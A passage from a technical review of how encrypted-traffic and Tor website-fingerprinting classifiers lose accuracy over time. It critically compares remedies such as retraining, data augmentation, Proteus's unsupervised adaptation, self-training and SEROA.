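The same figures give a rough estimate for a classifier of 100 services. This assumes that a full training set has 100 labeled flows per service, that ten per service are enough for a weekly update, and that the services change about as fast as Shusterman's websites. Both policies start with one full training run. The last row also assumes that the operator generates every flow on a single device, at 30 seconds per flow.

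| | Full retraining every week | Incremental update every week |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled flows per week after the first | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Labeled flows per year | 520,000 | 61,000 |
| Training runs from scratch | 52 | 1 |
| Short updates | 0 | 51 |
| Device time per year | 181 days | 21 days |

Cutting the weekly update to two flows per service would reduce the yearly total to 20,200 flows, but accuracy would fall by 0.27 points per week, or about 14 points by the end of the year. Full retraining only after alarms would need about 340,000 flows a year if alarms were as frequent as in Soukup's year-long test, which had 33.

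Both yearly totals would be five times as high if the operator used 500 flows per service, as Guan's team did. Rare services require even more labeling if the operator labels randomly chosen live flows instead of generating them. To find ten flows from a service that makes up one flow in a thousand, the operator would have to label about 10,000, ten times the weekly budget. A readable SNI makes this easy because software can do the labeling, but ECH removes that option by encrypting the SNI.

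### Training on variations of old traffic

An operator who knows roughly how traffic will vary can imitate that variation in the training data, a technique called data augmentation. For example, a link with a slightly lower segment limit would make TCP cut the 3,361-byte burst from the certificate example into 1,400, 1,400 and 561 bytes instead of 1,460, 1,460 and 441. In *Rosetta*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2023) trained models on flows altered to reflect TCP's behavior, so that the models would learn features that remain reliable across networks. A short summary of the paper reports significantly better classification in diverse network environments.

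Bahramali and colleagues developed NetAugment for Tor the same year. It resizes incoming bursts of cells to imitate edits to a page, inserts outgoing bursts to imitate the extra control cells that a slow circuit can produce, and merges incoming bursts to imitate a faster circuit. It leaves the first 20 cells unchanged because they usually belong to the connection's setup. NetCLR, the model from the same study, trains on unlabeled pairs of altered visits and then needs only a few labeled visits per site.

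With five labeled visits per site from fast connections, NetCLR was 80 percent accurate on visits over slow connections, compared with 64.4 percent for an earlier method. With 20 labeled visits per site, it was 72 percent accurate on visits recorded more than five years after its pre-training data, compared with 51 percent for the earlier method.

A later test suggests that the fresh labels were essential. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Website Fingerprinting Attacks against Traffic Drift*, trained several attacks on Tor visits and tested them 270 days later without updating them. NetCLR's F1 score was 43.9 percent, compared with 44.5 percent for DF, the same network without augmentation.

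*Data Augmentation for Traffic Classification* (2024) found that augmenting training data by reordering or masking packets works better than changing the magnitudes of their features. This may be because packet sizes help identify a service, so changing them can make one service's flow resemble another's.

Augmentation seems especially suitable for protocol changes, because standards often specify the new message sizes before most traffic switches, while page redesigns come without such notice. Before most browsers adopted post-quantum key exchange, for example, an operator could have added 1,184 bytes to each recorded ClientHello and 1,088 to each server reply.

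### How Proteus adapts without labels

Deng and Zhang's team also built Proteus, which fine-tunes a trained website-fingerprinting model (RF by default) using unlabeled traffic that the attacker records between the user and the Tor guard.

First, Proteus makes the model's internal features for new visits resemble those for old visits. It measures the difference between the two sets with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

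MMD² = mean k(old, old) + mean k(new, new) − 2 × mean k(old, new)

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity k is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart, and σ sets how quickly it falls. Suppose the model reduces each visit to one number. Visits to site A used to produce 0 and visits to site B 4, but they now produce 1 and 5. With σ = 1, MMD² is 0.39. If fine-tuning moves the new values back to 0 and 4, MMD² becomes zero and the old boundary between the sites works again. Proteus also keeps training on the old labeled visits, so that fine-tuning doesn't make the model worse at separating sites.

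Second, Proteus trains the model to make more confident predictions by reducing the entropy of each one, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one site gets all the probability. For two sites, entropy is 0.69 at equal odds and 0.33 at 90 to 10. The model could lower its entropy by giving every visit the same label, so Proteus also trains it to spread its predictions across sites within each batch.

Third, Proteus trains the model on some of the model's own predictions, called pseudo-labels. It fits two bell curves to the entropies in a batch, on the assumption that the lower-entropy curve contains the correct predictions. If a visit very probably belongs to that curve, Proteus uses the predicted site as its label.

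After 270 days, RF's F1 score was 59.6 percent without Proteus. Alignment alone raised it to 65.5, the entropy step alone to 76.7, and pseudo-labels alone to 76.0. All three together raised it to 82.3.

The team tested Proteus on 102 listed websites, using more than 350,000 visits from its own crawlers. The table gives RF's F1 scores in percent.

| Change between training and test | Without Proteus | With Proteus |
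|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 87.6 | 92.5 |
| 90 days | 72.0 | 90.7 |
| 270 days | 59.6 | 82.3 |
| 270 days, with visits to unlisted sites | 36.8 | 73.9 |
| Tor version 0.4.8 to 0.4.5 | About 63 | 88.3 |
| Client in Singapore to client in the United Kingdom | 17.4 | 84.6 |
| Homepages to other pages of the same sites | 44.8 | 55.2 |

The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 94 percent, is harder to interpret. It is a relative gain averaged over eight attacks, and at least some of the comparisons are between RF with Proteus and much weaker models without Proteus. For RF itself, the relative gain after 270 days was 38 percent.

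### What has to be true for Proteus to work?

Alignment works if each site's new traffic still resembles its own old traffic more than another site's. Like the drift detectors that use only features, Proteus would miss a swap of feature values between two sites. If A's visits moved from 0 to 4 and B's from 4 to 0, MMD² would be zero, although every label for the two sites would be wrong.

A change that affects all sites in a similar way is easier to correct. This may explain why Proteus gained the most when the client moved to another country, which changes the delay for every site. Pages other than the homepage differ from it in their own way on each site, and Proteus gained only about 10 points on them, reaching 55 percent, its lowest score in the table. That score seriously limits the attack because people rarely stay on homepages.

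Proteus also needs new visits to many sites. When the unlabeled traffic covered 100 sites, RF's accuracy after 270 days rose by 29.9 percent, but with 40 sites it rose by only 3.7 percent. A model can't adapt to a site that is missing from the new traffic. The reward for varied predictions may also do harm when the traffic covers few sites, because it is highest when visits are spread evenly over all sites. One person's browsing is usually concentrated on a few sites, so an attacker who watches a single user would probably gain much less than these tests suggest.

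Labels can still improve accuracy. Deng and colleagues compared ways of updating NetCLR. After 30 days, Proteus reached an F1 score of 70.6 percent, compared with 67.9 percent for fine-tuning on labeled visits. After 270 days, fine-tuning reached 56.8 percent and Proteus 52.7 percent, while using both reached 63.4 percent.

Computing power is not much of an obstacle. Proteus added about 1.5 milliseconds per visit on a graphics card, averaged over the eight attacks.

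### When a model learns from its own mistakes

Fine-tuning a classifier on its own pseudo-labels can reinforce its errors. Suppose an update makes 100 of app A's flows look like app B's, and the model confidently labels 70 of them as B. After fine-tuning on those labels, it may assign the other 30 to B as well. The model would then be more confident but less accurate, and the next round of pseudo-labels would contain more errors.

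Proteus's two bell curves only partly protect against wrong pseudo-labels, because they sort visits by confidence relative to the rest of the batch. Some visits will have lower entropy than others even if every prediction is wrong. Proteus still helped in the team's tests, so enough of its pseudo-labels were probably correct.

Chen and colleagues recorded traffic from six Chinese media apps on a real network from September 2023 to July 2024 and divided the flows into consecutive stages. After each of the first two test stages, they fine-tuned the model on flows that the model itself had labeled with a confidence above 0.997.

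| Model | F1 on held-out part of its own training data | F1 on final stage | Final-stage flows with confidence above 0.997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.9 | 59.5 | 41.7 |
| Fine-tuned once | 96.2 | 58.4 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuned twice | 98.2 | 59.0 | 68.2 |

All figures are percentages. Two rounds of self-training greatly increased the model's confidence but did not improve its final score.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless report a 9 percent improvement and a working life of more than eight months. The 9 percent seems to come from comparing the 98.2 percent in the table with the once-tuned model's 89.6 percent on the second stage. But the first score covers only flows that were easy for the earlier model, while the second covers all flows. On the final stage, where all three models were tested on the same flows, the gain disappeared.

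The 0.997 threshold also gives less assurance than it appears to. It comes from the normal distribution, in which 99.7 percent of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean, but a softmax score of 0.997 doesn't mean that a label has a 99.7 percent chance of being right.

The selection also favored QQ Music, the app that needed the least help. It supplied 77 percent of first-stage flows but 90 percent of the flows chosen for fine-tuning. Only 159 of 1,963 flows from the video service MGTV passed the threshold. A classifier will usually make fewer confident predictions about an app that has changed a lot, so self-training has little data for the apps where it is most needed.

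### Leaving unfamiliar traffic unlabeled

A classifier can also decline to label a flow when its confidence is low. Suppose a stale model labels 10,000 flows and gets 7,000 right. If it abstains on 3,000 flows, 2,000 of which it would have labeled wrongly, it gets 6,000 of the remaining 7,000 right. Its accuracy on labeled flows rises from 70 to 86 percent, but it labels 1,000 fewer flows correctly. This tradeoff may suit an analyst looking for a particular app, but not an operator who has to account for all traffic.

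A classifier needs to be able to abstain when users can visit sites outside its training set. Shusterman's team tested this with 70 listed and 30 unlisted sites, treating a visit as unlisted when the classifier's confidence was below 35 percent. Accuracy still declined over the months, and fine-tuning on fresh visits improved the score by only about 3 percent.

Self-training can make abstention less useful. With Chen's threshold of 0.997, the original model would have abstained on 58 percent of the final flows and the twice-tuned model on only 32 percent, although its F1 score was no better. Proteus lowers the entropy of its predictions by design, so an attacker who uses it may need another way to detect unfamiliar traffic.

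### Can service quality replace labels?

*SEROA* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) combines training that ignores unstable fields with updates based on how well the network serves its users. Its model has the same design as ET-BERT but is pre-trained differently. It predicts hidden bytes only in relatively stable fields, such as packet lengths and TLS message types. It also compares each flow with a copy that has new values for fields such as sequence numbers, time to live and key shares, and learns to give both similar features. A third task penalizes features that reveal when the flow was recorded.

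The team trained SEROA to sort CSTNET traffic into five types of service, using flows from before May 6, 2021, and tested it on later flows. Its macro-F1 was 82.2 percent, compared with about 75 percent for ET-BERT, YaTC and NetMamba. That was still 12 points lower than the 94.4 percent SEROA scored with a random split.

SEROA's advantage over ET-BERT was smaller with 89 separate apps, where it scored 72.1 percent and ET-BERT scored 69.9. A version trained only to predict stable bytes scored higher than both, at 74.7 percent, so the other two training tasks don't always help.

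Fields that were stable in 2021 can also change later. SEROA learns to ignore the value of a key share but not its length, so post-quantum key exchange would probably still disrupt it.

After deployment, SEROA uses measurements of service quality in place of labels. A base station divides its transmission power among users according to the services the classifier predicts. If the classifier mistakes a video stream for a chat, the station may divide its power badly and reduce overall quality. The system uses that drop to adjust the classifier's last layer. The signal is noisy because quality also drops when a user's reception is poor.

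Liu and colleagues tested these updates only in a simulated cell with six users. The simulator calculates quality as log(1 + r/R), where r is the user's data rate and R is the rate needed by the service actually in use. Every reward therefore depends on the correct label, even though the classifier never receives it. A real operator would have to measure quality without knowing which service the user is using.

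SEROA became more accurate on held-out traffic during these updates when both the layers and the encoder had already been trained on the labeled data. The other three models became less accurate with the same feedback, so an operator would need some labeled flows to check whether such updates were helping.

### Real traffic or simulated shifts?

The best evidence from long-running real traffic supports remedies that use labels. Soukup's team retrained on a year of traffic from the Czech network, and Azizi's team updated a smart-home classifier every week for two years. Both approaches prevented most of the decline in accuracy.

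Shusterman's data span 26 weeks and Proteus's span 270 days, so both include real changes to websites, but scripts made all the visits. Song's results suggest that a classifier that stays accurate on a crawler's later visits may not be accurate on real users' traffic. Some of Proteus's other tests, including those with several tabs open and those with the WTF-PAD defense, used altered versions of existing recordings. The tests with FRONT and with obfs4, a Tor tool for evading censorship, used traffic from working deployments.

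Among the methods that need no labels, Chen's was tested at length on a real network and did not improve the final score. Liu and colleagues say an industrial partner has deployed their method, but they give no results.

### Why no update can restore missing information

Let Y be the website, X its original traffic and Z the traffic after a protocol or defense has altered it. If the alteration depends on the website only through X, then for any classifier g:

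I(Y; g(Z)) ≤ I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here, I again denotes mutual information. The first inequality means that no calculation on the altered traffic can reveal more about the website than that traffic contains. Fresh labels, synthetic flows and pseudo-labels can improve g without changing Z.

If two equally popular sites now produce exactly the same trace, Proteus could make the model more confident in one of them, but the model would still be right only half the time.

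Proteus raised scores under WTF-PAD, obfs4 and FRONT, but this doesn't contradict the inequality. WTF-PAD and FRONT leave much of the information in place, and at least part of the loss under obfs4 must have come from mismatch, since the model had trained on undisguised traffic. Proteus was not tested against a constant-rate defense such as Tamaraw, which leaves only a page's padded length visible.

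An operator can sometimes recover accuracy by giving the model another input that still carries information, such as a longer packet window if post-quantum signatures fill the current one. The classifier then has to wait for more packets before it can label a flow.
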